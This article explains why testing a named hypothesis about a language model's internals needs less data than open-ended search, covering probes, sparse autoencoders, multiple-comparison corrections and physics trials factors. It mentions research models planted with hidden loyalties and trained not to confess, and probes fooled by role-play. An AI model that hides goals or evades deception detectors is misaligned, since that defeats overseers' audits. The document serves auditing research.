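# Why confirming a specific hypothesis about model internals is statistically easier than open-ended discovery

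## Two questions about a model's internals, and the statistics needed to compare them

Interpretability research examines a trained neural network's internal computations to learn how it produces its outputs. One intended use is auditing language models for faults such as deception, hidden goals or habitual flattery before a company releases them. A model's internal computations may contain evidence of these faults that its answers don't.

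An auditor can ask whether a model carries a particular deception signature, meaning a pattern in its internal numbers that researchers have already linked to deceptive answers. This question tests a *named hypothesis*, a claim about the model's internals that the auditor fixes before examining the test data, together with what would count against it. The auditor can also ask whether anything is wrong with the model. This question requires an *open-ended search*, which starts without such a claim and returns candidate findings.

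Testing a named hypothesis usually takes less data and yields fewer false findings than open-ended search. The size of the advantage depends on how many candidates the search covers, how much the auditor knows about the form of the signal, and how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. However, an auditor can test a badly chosen hypothesis quickly, with very low error rates, and learn almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

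### Activations, probes, features and circuits

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The activations for one token at one layer form a vector in a space with thousands of dimensions. Models often represent a concept as a direction in this space, and the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites models in which some concepts are represented differently.

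A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on activations to detect one specified property. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a deception probe on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model each factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a classifier to tell from the activations at layer 20 which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the classifier could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The trained classifier gives a direction in activation space. Scoring each token of a new answer along this direction and averaging the results gives the answer a single score, and a high score is the deception signature.

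Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that researchers train to represent activations using only a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a *feature*, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each input. Researchers don't choose the features beforehand, so they have to work out afterwards what each one represents. One dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million features.

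A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They typically look for one by replacing a component's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changes.

Sharkey and colleagues sort these methods by where the researcher starts. Someone using a probe starts from a role, such as "represents deception", and looks for the part of the network that fills it, so a probe can find only concepts that somebody already thought to look for. With an SAE, the researcher starts from the parts and looks for their roles. Circuit research mixes the two, since a human picks the behaviour and the procedure then finds the components.

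Scoring any of these methods requires models whose faults are already known. Researchers therefore deliberately train undesirable behaviours, called *planted faults*, into models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 such models in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, by two training methods. They then used two other methods to train the models not to confess.

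### What the auditor specifies, and what counts as an answer

To test for the deception signature, the auditor must first write down the direction, the layer, the rule for combining scores across tokens, the sets of honest and deceptive answers to compare, whether the score should rise or fall, and how large a difference counts as a detection. The test then gives a yes-or-no result with known error rates, but the result applies only to that signature on that kind of answer.

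An open-ended search needs a different specification, which states what tools the searcher may use, how long the search may run, and who judges the results. In AuditBench the searcher is an AI agent, which questions the target model and uses any extra tools the experimenters supply. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten predictions in ordinary language. A second language model judges whether any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. The agent loses no credit if the other nine are wrong, so the success rate measures how often a search finds the planted behaviour but not how many false findings come with it. An auditor of a real model has no answer key, so the ten predictions are leads to follow up.

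*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that treats interpretability findings as statistical estimates, offers a more general way to describe the difference. It characterises every method by the questions an explanation should answer, the set of explanations the method allows, and the measure of how well an explanation answers those questions. Naming a hypothesis reduces the set of allowed explanations to one, while an open-ended search leaves it very large. The paper argues that when several explanations fit equally well, the chance of recovering a spurious one grows with the size and complexity of that set.

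Statisticians describe the range between these extremes as a spectrum from confirmatory to exploratory research, which *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) treats as a continuum. Four points on it matter for audits.

At one end the auditor tests a single fixed direction, as with the probe above.

The next case is a list of candidates. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, including white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. Each probe is as precisely specified as a single one would be, but an auditor who runs all 16 has 16 chances of a false alarm and must correct for them. These chances overlap, however, because six of the probes gave scores that correlated with one another at 0.84 or more. The list therefore contains fewer than 16 separate candidates.

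Testing for any departure from normal processing is more open-ended. The auditor specifies what normal processing looks like, usually by collecting activations on trusted inputs, and flags cases in which the model reaches its output in an unusual way. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. Like the single probe, it gives a yes-or-no answer, but the signal may take any form, and a yes doesn't show what differs or whether the difference is harmful.

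Reading through an SAE's features for anything worrying is an example of the most open-ended kind of search, which starts without a list of things to look for. The most ambitious version is "enumerative safety", in which researchers would identify every component of a network and conclude that no dangerous mechanism is among them.

### A worked test: 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers

One small example illustrates the statistical terms needed to compare these cases. Suppose an auditor has a deception probe and 200 answers it was not trained on, 100 honest and 100 deceptive. The auditor wants to know whether the probe gives the deceptive answers higher scores on average.

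The *null hypothesis* is that the two kinds of answer have the same average score. We measure scores in units of their standard deviation within each group, and suppose that the deceptive answers average 0.4 units higher. The typical difference that chance alone would produce between two samples of 100 is the standard error, here √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. The observed difference is therefore 0.4/0.14, or about 2.8 standard errors.

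An *effect size in standard errors* measures how large an effect is relative to the noise. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two trials that both observe a difference of 3. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1.

The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. For the probe it is about 0.002. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading this as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and they stress that the p-value also depends on the other assumptions. Here, those include that the 200 answers are independent, which fails if they are rewordings of 20 questions, and that nobody picked this result out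 for its small p-value. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the full set of assumptions poorly, but not which assumption is responsible.

Before looking at the scores, the auditor chooses a cut-off, say p below 0.05. This fixes the *false positive rate*, the probability that the test reports an effect when there is none, at 5%. In the example the cut-off corresponds to 1.64 standard errors, or an observed difference of 0.23. *Power* is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when it is present. With n answers of each kind, a true difference of d units equals d√(n/2) standard errors, so the auditor needs four times the data to double it. For a true difference of 0.4:

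| Answers of each kind | Standard error | True effect in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.28 | 1.4 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 88% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 99% |

An auditor with 25 answers of each kind would miss this signature more than half the time. A negative result from a test this small is weak evidence that the model is clean.

Researchers measure how well the probe sorts individual answers with a different quantity, the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If the scores follow bell curves, a difference of 0.4 units between the averages gives an AUROC of only 0.61. The auditor can therefore be nearly certain that deceptive answers score higher on average, even though the probe is almost useless for flagging any one of them.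 An AUROC of 0.95 requires averages about 2.3 units apart, a difference that a handful of answers of each kind would be enough to detect.

Published probe scores vary widely with the kind of deception. The general-purpose probe that Natarajan and colleagues used as a baseline scored 0.984 on a set of straightforward lies the model was told to tell. The same probe scored 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. A named hypothesis therefore needs a more specific label than "deception".

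Even a high AUROC may reflect something other than deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther. One probe from earlier work separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.901, but all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a role-play instruction. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same role-play instruction, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.328.

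For the same reason, the right baseline is sometimes stricter than a coin flip. It can be a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe on a fully randomised network still classified film reviews as positive or negative more accurately than chance.

### Three senses of "easier"

Calling a named hypothesis easier to test can mean that it needs less data (fewer answers, prompts or model runs) to reach the same power at the same false positive rate. It can also mean that testing it produces fewer false findings. An auditor who receives a list of findings wants to know what share of them is wrong, and the false positive rate of each test isn't enough to determine that. The expected value of that share is the *false discovery rate* (FDR), which also depends on how many of the candidates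 were real.

Confirming a hypothesis is also easier in a third sense, because it leaves less to interpret afterwards than a search does. When the signature test comes back positive, the auditor already has a description of what was found, though they still have to check that it is right. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents for both kinds of task. One builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. Another holds hundreds of conversations with a model to draw out concerning behaviour that nobody has specified, and passes many suspicious transcripts to a human for review. SAE features also need checking, since a label such as "deception" on a feature is itself a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

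The three do not always occur together. A test for any departure from normal can hold its false positive rate at 5%, but someone must still work out what a detected departure means. A low rate of false findings is also not always the right aim. Lange and colleagues associate exploratory research with sensitivity (finding what might work) and confirmatory research with specificity (weeding out false positives). An auditor searching for unknown faults may sensibly accept many false leads to avoid missing a real fault, if someone tests the leads later.

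### When a hypothesis counts as named

Those later tests need fresh data. A hypothesis counts as named only if the auditor fixed it before seeing the data used to test it, since *Preregistration of exploratory research* points out that the same data cannot be used both to generate a hypothesis and to test it. An auditor who notices an odd feature, thinks of an explanation and then cites the same observation as confirmation has done a search, however specific the explanation sounds. This practice is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), and Lange and colleagues note that researchers can do it without meaning to.

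Splitting the data is one remedy. Natarajan and colleagues found that their baseline probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets, while choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Part of that gain could be luck, since the highest of 16 scores tends to overstate how good the probe is. So they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and scored all 16 on the other half, which made each chosen probe a hypothesis specified before the test. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the choice carried real information even though it usually missed the best probe on the second half.

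An auditor has to choose even the sign of the score in advance. One of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested compares a model's activations when it answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?". On the role-play answers, it had an AUROC of 0.196. An auditor who saw that figure and reversed the sign could report 0.804, which would look respectable. On the version where the same instruction precedes both kinds of answer, the original sign gave 0.655, so the reversed probe would have scored 0.345.

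## What it costs to search many candidates

Reversing the sign of a score gives an auditor two candidates instead of one, while a sparse autoencoder gives tens of thousands. Suppose the auditor has no particular deception signature in mind and compares the 100 honest and 100 deceptive answers on each of the 32,768 features in a dictionary, testing at the 0.05 cut-off whether the deceptive answers score higher. If no feature is related to deception, the auditor should still expect about 1,640 false alarms, or 5% of the tests.

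*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a case in which a researcher with 32,000 features finds hundreds that seem to track sentiment. It warns that most may be false positives, and that interpretability researchers often report such correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Keeping only the strongest features doesn't rule out noise, because the largest of many noise scores is itself large. The probability that one noise score exceeds z standard errors falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among m noise scores, the expected number above z is therefore about m·e^(−z²/2), which drops to one when z = √(2 ln m). For 32,768 features, this gives z ≈ 4.6. This estimate is slightly too high, and the largest noise score is typically about 4.1 standard errors.

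With 100 answers of each kind, a score of 4.1 standard errors corresponds to an apparent difference of 0.58 standard deviations. The real signature in the earlier example was a difference of only 0.4 standard deviations, or 2.8 standard errors. If it were one feature in this dictionary, about 77 noise features would typically rank above it.

### The Bonferroni correction

One remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to make each test stricter by using a cut-off of 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. The chance of at least one false alarm in the whole search can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, which is then 5%. For 32,768 features, the correction requires a p-value below about 0.0000015, or a score above 4.67 standard errors.

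The argument holds however the tests are related to one another. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), a review of how particle physicists correct for searching, compares the Bonferroni correction with the exact result for independent tests. If the smallest of the m p-values is p, the probability that noise produces one at least as small is 1 − (1 − p)^m, which is almost equal to mp when mp is small. The correction is therefore only slightly stricter than necessary when the candidates are independent.

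A Bonferroni correction can be much too strict when the tests overlap. In one of the review's simulations, the researchers scanned for a bump at 350 closely spaced positions. Neighbouring positions used much of the same data, so the right correction was a factor of about 50 instead of 350. SAE features that activate on similar text overlap in the same way, so a Bonferroni cut-off for a dictionary may be stricter than it needs to be. An auditor who can tolerate some false findings can instead limit the false discovery rate, which usually permits a more lenient cut-off.

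### How much more data a listed search needs

A stricter cut-off makes real effects harder to detect. To pass a cut-off 80% of the time, a true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. A one-sided test of one named feature at the 0.05 level has a cut-off of 1.64 standard errors, so the effect must be about 2.49 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction for searching 32,768 features raises the cut-off to 4.67 standard errors, so the effect must be about 5.51.

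An effect measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the amount of data, so the search needs (5.51/2.49)² ≈ 4.9 times as much data as the single test. The table repeats this calculation for other lists and gives the number of answers needed when the true difference is 0.4 standard deviations.

| Candidates | Cut-off in standard errors | Effect needed for 80% power | Answers of each kind | Data relative to one candidate |
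|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 2.49 | 77 | 1 |
| 16 | 2.73 | 3.58 | 160 | 2.1 |
| 32,768 | 4.67 | 5.51 | 379 | 4.9 |
| 1 million | 5.33 | 6.17 | 476 | 6.2 |
| 16 million | 5.81 | 6.65 | 553 | 7.2 |

The amount of data needed to search m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m, because the cut-off rises roughly as √(2 ln m) and the data requirement rises as the square of the cut-off. Searching a dictionary as large as GPT-4's, with 16 million features, takes only about seven times the data of a single test. Doubling a dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 features adds about 5% to the data needed.

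The effect size is typically the least certain of the quantities that determine a test's power, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out in a primer for brain-imaging researchers. If the true difference is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the number of answers required in every row of the table quadruples. Overestimating the effect size by a factor of two therefore raises the number of answers required nearly as much as searching the whole 32,768-feature dictionary does.

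So the number of candidates alone doesn't explain why open-ended discovery is hard. For many behaviours, an auditor could have the model write another 300 answers of each kind at little expense. But the calculation depends on two conditions that real searches often don't meet.

The candidates must be on a list. If no feature in the dictionary corresponds to the mechanism, extra answers won't reveal it. Searching through unlisted directions is a different and harder problem.

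Each test must also be valid at the new cut-off of 0.0000015, which lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where the bell-curve approximation is least reliable. The approximation is especially poor for a feature that activates on only three of the 200 answers. The auditor can avoid it by shuffling the "honest" and "deceptive" labels at random and counting how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. But measuring a p-value that small takes at least 655,000 shuffles per feature.

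### Trials factors in particle physics

Physicists who look for a new particle face the same problem with a continuous range of candidates. The particle appears as an excess of events at its mass, and if theory doesn't predict the mass, they scan a range of values for the largest excess. They calculate a *local p-value* as though they had chosen the mass where they found it in advance. They also calculate a *global p-value*, which is the probability that noise alone would produce an excess at least as significant anywhere in the range.

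Physicists call the ratio of the global to the local p-value the *trials factor* and the underlying problem the *look-elsewhere effect*. They usually express p-values as the equivalent number of standard errors, written σ.

The search for the Higgs boson at CERN shows how large the correction can be. In data from 2011, the ATLAS experiment saw a 2.9σ excess near 126 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), with a local p-value of about 0.002. *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012) reports that noise had about a 15% chance of producing an excess at least that significant somewhere between 110 and 600 GeV, which makes the trials factor about 80.

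After adding data from 2012, ATLAS reported a 5.9σ excess at about the same mass in *Observation of a new particle* (2012). The local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1σ. The trials factor had risen to 100, but the local p-value was so small that the correction no longer threatened the conclusion.

It rises because a continuous scan doesn't have a fixed number of candidates. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, derived an approximation for the usual case of one unknown location:

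trials factor ≈ 1 + √(π/2) · N · Z

Here Z is the local significance in standard errors and N is the effective number of independent regions in the range. In the paper's example, N was 5.6, which gives a trials factor of about 22 for a 3σ excess and 36 for a 5σ one. Estimating N took only 100 simulations, whereas measuring a 5σ global p-value directly takes about ten million.

Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, explain intuitively why the trials factor grows with Z. They relate it to the size of the search range divided by the uncertainty in the signal's location. A stronger excess can be located more precisely, so the same range contains more distinguishable places where it could have appeared.

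Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the correction is necessary only because the local p-value compares the largest score from a scan with the scores that noise produces at a single location. If the physicists repeatedly run the full scan on simulated data without a signal and record the largest score each time, they can compare the largest observed score with these simulated maxima, and the resulting p-value is already global.

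An auditor searching SAE features can shuffle the honest and deceptive labels, repeat the entire search, and record the top score. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how high the top score tends to be by luck. The real top score must exceed 95% of the top scores from shuffled labels. This method automatically accounts for overlap between features, and it needs far fewer shuffles than estimating a tiny p-value for each feature.

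The comparison is also useful when the searcher is a person. Grosso and colleagues describe a 1960s program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred it had simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

### Deciding what counts as "elsewhere"

The trials factor depends on the range the researchers count as searched. CMS, the other experiment that discovered the Higgs boson, reported a local significance of 5.0σ in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV* (2012). The global significance was 4.6σ for a search range of 115 to 130 GeV and 4.5σ for 110 to 145 GeV. These correspond to trials factors of about 7 and 12 for the same excess.

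Choosing a mass range is easier than deciding what else counts as "elsewhere". Grosso and colleagues describe definitions that widen from one distribution to every related analysis, and finally to everything a laboratory does. Nobody formally corrects for everything a laboratory does. Physicists instead require 5σ for a discovery, a convention that the review traces partly to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. He estimated that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for several 4σ flukes and hundreds of 3σ ones.

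A broad search can still have a well-defined global p-value if the researchers automate all of it. The CDF experiment at the Tevatron collider scanned 5,036 distributions in 399 categories of collision without targeting a particular new particle. The physicists corrected for the size of the search by running the complete procedure on simulated collisions without new physics, which works because a computer can repeat every choice in the search.

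Interpretability researchers make many choices that no program records. Suppose an auditor wants to test a deception probe but hasn't chosen among 32 layers, four datasets, three ways to combine the token scores, and two performance measures. This single hypothesis then has 768 versions. Testing them all at the 0.05 level would produce about 38 false alarms on average if there were nothing to find. A Bonferroni correction would raise the data requirement 3.5-fold, which is most of the increase needed to search a 32,768-feature dictionary. An auditor who specifies the concept but not the measurement therefore loses much of the advantage of testing a specific hypothesis.

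Researchers often have good reasons to search across layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested probes for social bias and found that the last layer was never the best in its harder tests on two older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. The best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's, and which layer was best varied with the model and the kind of bias. The paper recommends scanning the layers of each model, which adds little computation. But the highest score in a scan can't be lower than the last layer's score on the same data, so luck could account for part of the smaller gains.

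Counting choices after the fact is even harder. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. The count should also include the analyses they would have tried if the earlier ones had failed, which nobody can list with confidence. The Bonferroni correction depends on the number of candidates, and there is no reliable number to use in this situation.

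### How selection inflates the winning estimate

Searching also inflates estimates of effect size. If an auditor measures 16 independent probes, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error of each measurement might be 0.03, which is roughly the precision that 130 answers of each kind would give. The largest of the 16 random errors then averages 1.77 standard errors, so the best-scoring probe looks about 0.05 better than it is, and the auditor reports an AUROC of about 0.80. The exaggeration grows with the number of candidates, m, again roughly as √(2 ln m).

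A strict cut-off also tends to inflate the estimates for individual features that pass it. With 100 answers of each kind, a feature passes the Bonferroni cut-off for 32,768 candidates only if its observed difference is at least 0.66 standard deviations. A feature with a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations passes about 3% of the time, and its estimate is then at least 65% too high.

This problem can be severe in low-powered brain research. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* compared electrical brain activity in people with and without several psychiatric diagnoses, using both small samples and the full dataset. With samples of 30, average power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the features that reached significance had estimated effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset.

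Classifiers built from selected features can appear accurate even when every feature is noise. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports a simulation with 80 samples in each of two classes and 20,000 random features unrelated to the classes. When the researchers used all the samples to choose features whose averages differed between the classes, a linear classifier reached 91% accuracy on its test samples, even though its true accuracy was at best 50%.

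The filter in that simulation was mild, because it kept features with a difference above only 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than one standard error at this sample size. No single feature needed a large difference, because the classifier could add up thousands of small accidental ones that were also present in the test samples. The same could happen to an auditor who picks SAE features using an entire dataset and then trains a classifier on part of it.

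Even when a search finds a real signal in the right place, it still overstates the signal's strength on average. *The Greedy Bump Bias* (Dorigo, 2026) studies fits that adjust a signal's position or shape on the same data used to measure its strength. The best fit tends to shift towards nearby noise that makes the signal look stronger. For a strong signal, the average exaggeration is D/(2Q) standard errors, where D is the number of adjustable settings and Q is the signal's true strength in standard errors. With one setting and a 5σ signal, this is only 0.1 standard errors. When the signal is weak, a noise peak elsewhere can exceed it, so the size of the whole search matters again.

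### Searching on one part of the data and confirming on another

These errors all come from choosing a candidate and testing it on the same data, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls circular analysis or "double dipping". Splitting the data avoids them, because the auditor can search freely on one part and still run a valid test on the other. In the simulation with 20,000 noise features, choosing features on the training samples alone lowered the test accuracy from 91% to between 45% and 56%, which is close to chance.

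*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose one of 32 layers for its probes by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a probe on four-fifths of the training data and scores it on the remaining fifth. Because the choice used only the training data, it couldn't inflate the results on the separate evaluation sets.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select SAE features and a separate 1,755 to measure the effects of altering them. They also say they chose their opening example after the main analyses, and give the rule they used. A reader can therefore treat the example as an illustration and rely on the results from the separate prompts as evidence.

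Splitting the data reduces power, because neither step uses all of it. The auditor with 379 answers of each kind had enough for a Bonferroni search of 32,768 features to detect a difference of 0.4 with 80% power. Suppose they instead search on half of the answers and test only the top feature on the other half. If one feature is real and the rest are independent noise, they find and confirm the real one only about 40% of the time, mostly because a noise feature often ranks first. Testing the top 50 features on the second half, with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, raises this to about 65%.

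| Procedure with 379 answers of each kind | Chance of finding and confirming the real feature |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni search on all the answers | 80% |
| Search on half, confirm the top feature on the other half | 40% |
| Search on half, confirm the top 50 on the other half | 65% |

If the auditor searches one half of the data and tests 50 selected features on the other half, the correction only has to cover those 50 tests, however many layers, datasets and measures the auditor tried in the search. The estimates from the second half are also free of the inflation from the search, although picking the best of the 50 would introduce some again. Using all the data is more powerful when the search is a fixed program that the auditor can rerun on shuffled labels. But after months of informal exploration, a fresh sample is usually the only way to get a valid p-value.

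Researchers can reduce the loss by rotating the parts of the data, so that each is used once for testing and the others for searching. Grosso and colleagues caution that this leaves a small bias, because the searches share most of their data. For physics searches without a specific signal in mind, they recommend treating any anomaly above 3σ as a lead, and claiming a discovery only after a targeted analysis of new data.

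New data are often easier to get from a language model than from a particle collider, so an auditor can search all the existing answers and then have the model produce more for the confirming test. If the true difference is 0.4, testing one candidate with 80% power takes 77 new answers of each kind. Testing 50 candidates with the same power takes about 193 of each kind.

The auditor should not base the size of that second sample on the estimate from the search. If a feature just passed the Bonferroni cut-off with an apparent difference of 0.66, an auditor who relied on that estimate would collect only 28 new answers of each kind. If the true difference is 0.4, the confirming test would then have only about 45% power, so it would fail to confirm a real finding more often than not.

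Fresh answers also can't correct a fault in how the auditor collects them. In the role-play data from von Klinski and colleagues, for instance, both halves of a random split would have the same flaw, so a probe that detected role-play would pass the confirming test as a lie detector.

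## What share of the findings is false

Suppose an auditor avoids all of these mistakes and a test for a deception signature comes back positive. The probability that the model has the signature depends on both the p-value and how plausible the signature was before the test.

### From prior odds to the share of true findings

Imagine an auditor who tests many hypotheses, of which a share π are true. A true hypothesis passes the test with a probability equal to the test's power. A false one passes with a probability equal to the false positive rate, α. True findings therefore make up π × power of all the hypotheses, and false findings make up (1 − π) × α. The share of findings that are true is:

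share true = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

The same result is simpler in terms of odds. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, writes R for the prior odds, the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested. After a positive result the odds become:

R × power / α

With 80% power and a 0.05 cut-off, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16.

Suppose the named hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.3. Out of 1,000 hypotheses of this quality, 300 are true, and the tests detect 240 of them. The 700 false ones produce 35 false alarms. So 240 of the 275 positive results, or 87%, are true.

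Now suppose the auditor scans 10,000 features, ten of which are real, with the same power and no correction for multiple comparisons. The scan detects eight of the ten and produces about 500 false alarms, so only 1.6% of its findings are true. Each test is as good as before, but the prior probability that a feature is real has fallen from 0.3 to 0.001.

At this power and cut-off, a positive result is more likely true than false only if the prior is above about 6%. The value of 0.3 is an illustration. An auditor could estimate the prior from how often similar signatures have held up in other models.

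Of the 1,000 named hypotheses, 725 test negative, and 60 of those are true. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a hypothesis is true from 30% to about 8%.

The 87% figure is an average over weak and strong positive results. If the true effect is 2.49 standard errors, the size that gives 80% power, a score that barely passes the cut-off is only 2.7 times as likely with the effect as without it, and raises the probability that the effect is real from 30% to 54%. A score of three standard errors is 79 times as likely and raises the probability to 97%. Goodman and Greenland (2007) object that Ioannidis's model greatly understates how much evidence a study can provide. An auditor who has the actual score should use it, not just the fact that it passed.

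Ioannidis also includes a bias term, u, which is the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but researchers report as positive because of flaws in the design, data, analysis or reporting. If u is 0.1, the effective false positive rate rises from 5% to 14.5%, and the share of positive findings that are true falls from 87% to 71% for the named hypothesis. The role-play data that made a weak lie detector look accurate would count as bias in this sense.

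*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false. But a feature's association with deception can be strong, weak or almost zero, and a test with enough data will detect even a trivial association. Some findings that count as true will therefore be useless.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Researchers can raise the share of a search's findings that are true by using a stricter cut-off. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sets a more lenient cut-off than the Bonferroni correction because it limits the false discovery rate.

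The auditor first chooses a limit, q, for the false discovery rate and sorts the m features by p-value, from smallest to largest. The auditor then finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r/m, and reports the first r features. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) sets out this rule.

Here is the procedure for ten features, with q = 0.05:

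| Rank | p-value | Limit for this rank | Within the limit? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | No | No |

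Rank 4 is the largest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so the auditor reports the features at ranks 1 to 4. This includes the feature at rank 3, even though its p-value is above its limit. The auditor would report six features with an uncorrected 0.05 cut-off and two with a Bonferroni correction.

The rule works because noise produces, on average, at most m × t p-values below a cut-off of t. A cut-off of 0.019 therefore lets through at most 0.19 false findings on average, which is just under 5% of the four features reported. Raising the cut-off to 0.032 would add a fifth feature but increase that maximum to 0.32, or 6.4% of five. The procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false findings within the limit.

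*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) states that Bonferroni controls the probability of any false positive, whereas Benjamini-Hochberg controls the expected proportion of false discoveries. If a Benjamini-Hochberg search with q = 0.05 reports 200 features, the auditor should expect up to about ten of them to be false, without knowing which. This limit applies to the average over many searches, so a particular list can contain a higher proportion of false features.

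If there is nothing to find, the two guarantees are the same. Every finding is then false, so the false share is 100% whenever the search reports anything, and the average stays at 5% only if the search reports nothing 95% of the time. The lenient procedure therefore doesn't make an auditor more likely to raise a false alarm about a model with no deception-related features.

The next table shows how much data each procedure needs to detect eight of the ten real features in the scan of 10,000, assuming the features are independent.

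| Procedure | Data relative to a single test | False findings | Share of findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Bonferroni, 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.05 | 99% |

With about four times the data, a corrected search gives a higher share of true findings than the single named test, whose share was 87%. The scan's share was only 1.6% because it had no correction, not because it was a search. If the auditor can't collect more data, however, the correction removes nearly all the real findings along with the false ones, because each real feature has less than a 3% chance of passing the Bonferroni cut-off.

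The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure helps most when many features are real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 features were real, it would need only about twice the data of a single test, compared with 4.5 times for Bonferroni, because a longer list of true findings allows more false ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about circuits, lists both methods as options for researchers who scan many components and keep the best-looking result.

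Retesting findings on fresh data also raises the share that are true, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show for research in general. If the auditor retests the 508 findings from the uncorrected scan, about six real features and 25 false ones pass again, so 20% are true. After a second retest, about five real features and one false one remain, and 80% are true. Each retest multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 16 but loses a fifth of the real features.

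### Knockoffs

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for some forms of dependence. Another problem is that SAE features often overlap. If one feature activates on gloomy words and another on negative reviews, both will be associated with negative sentiment, even if the gloomy-word feature adds no information beyond what the other provides.

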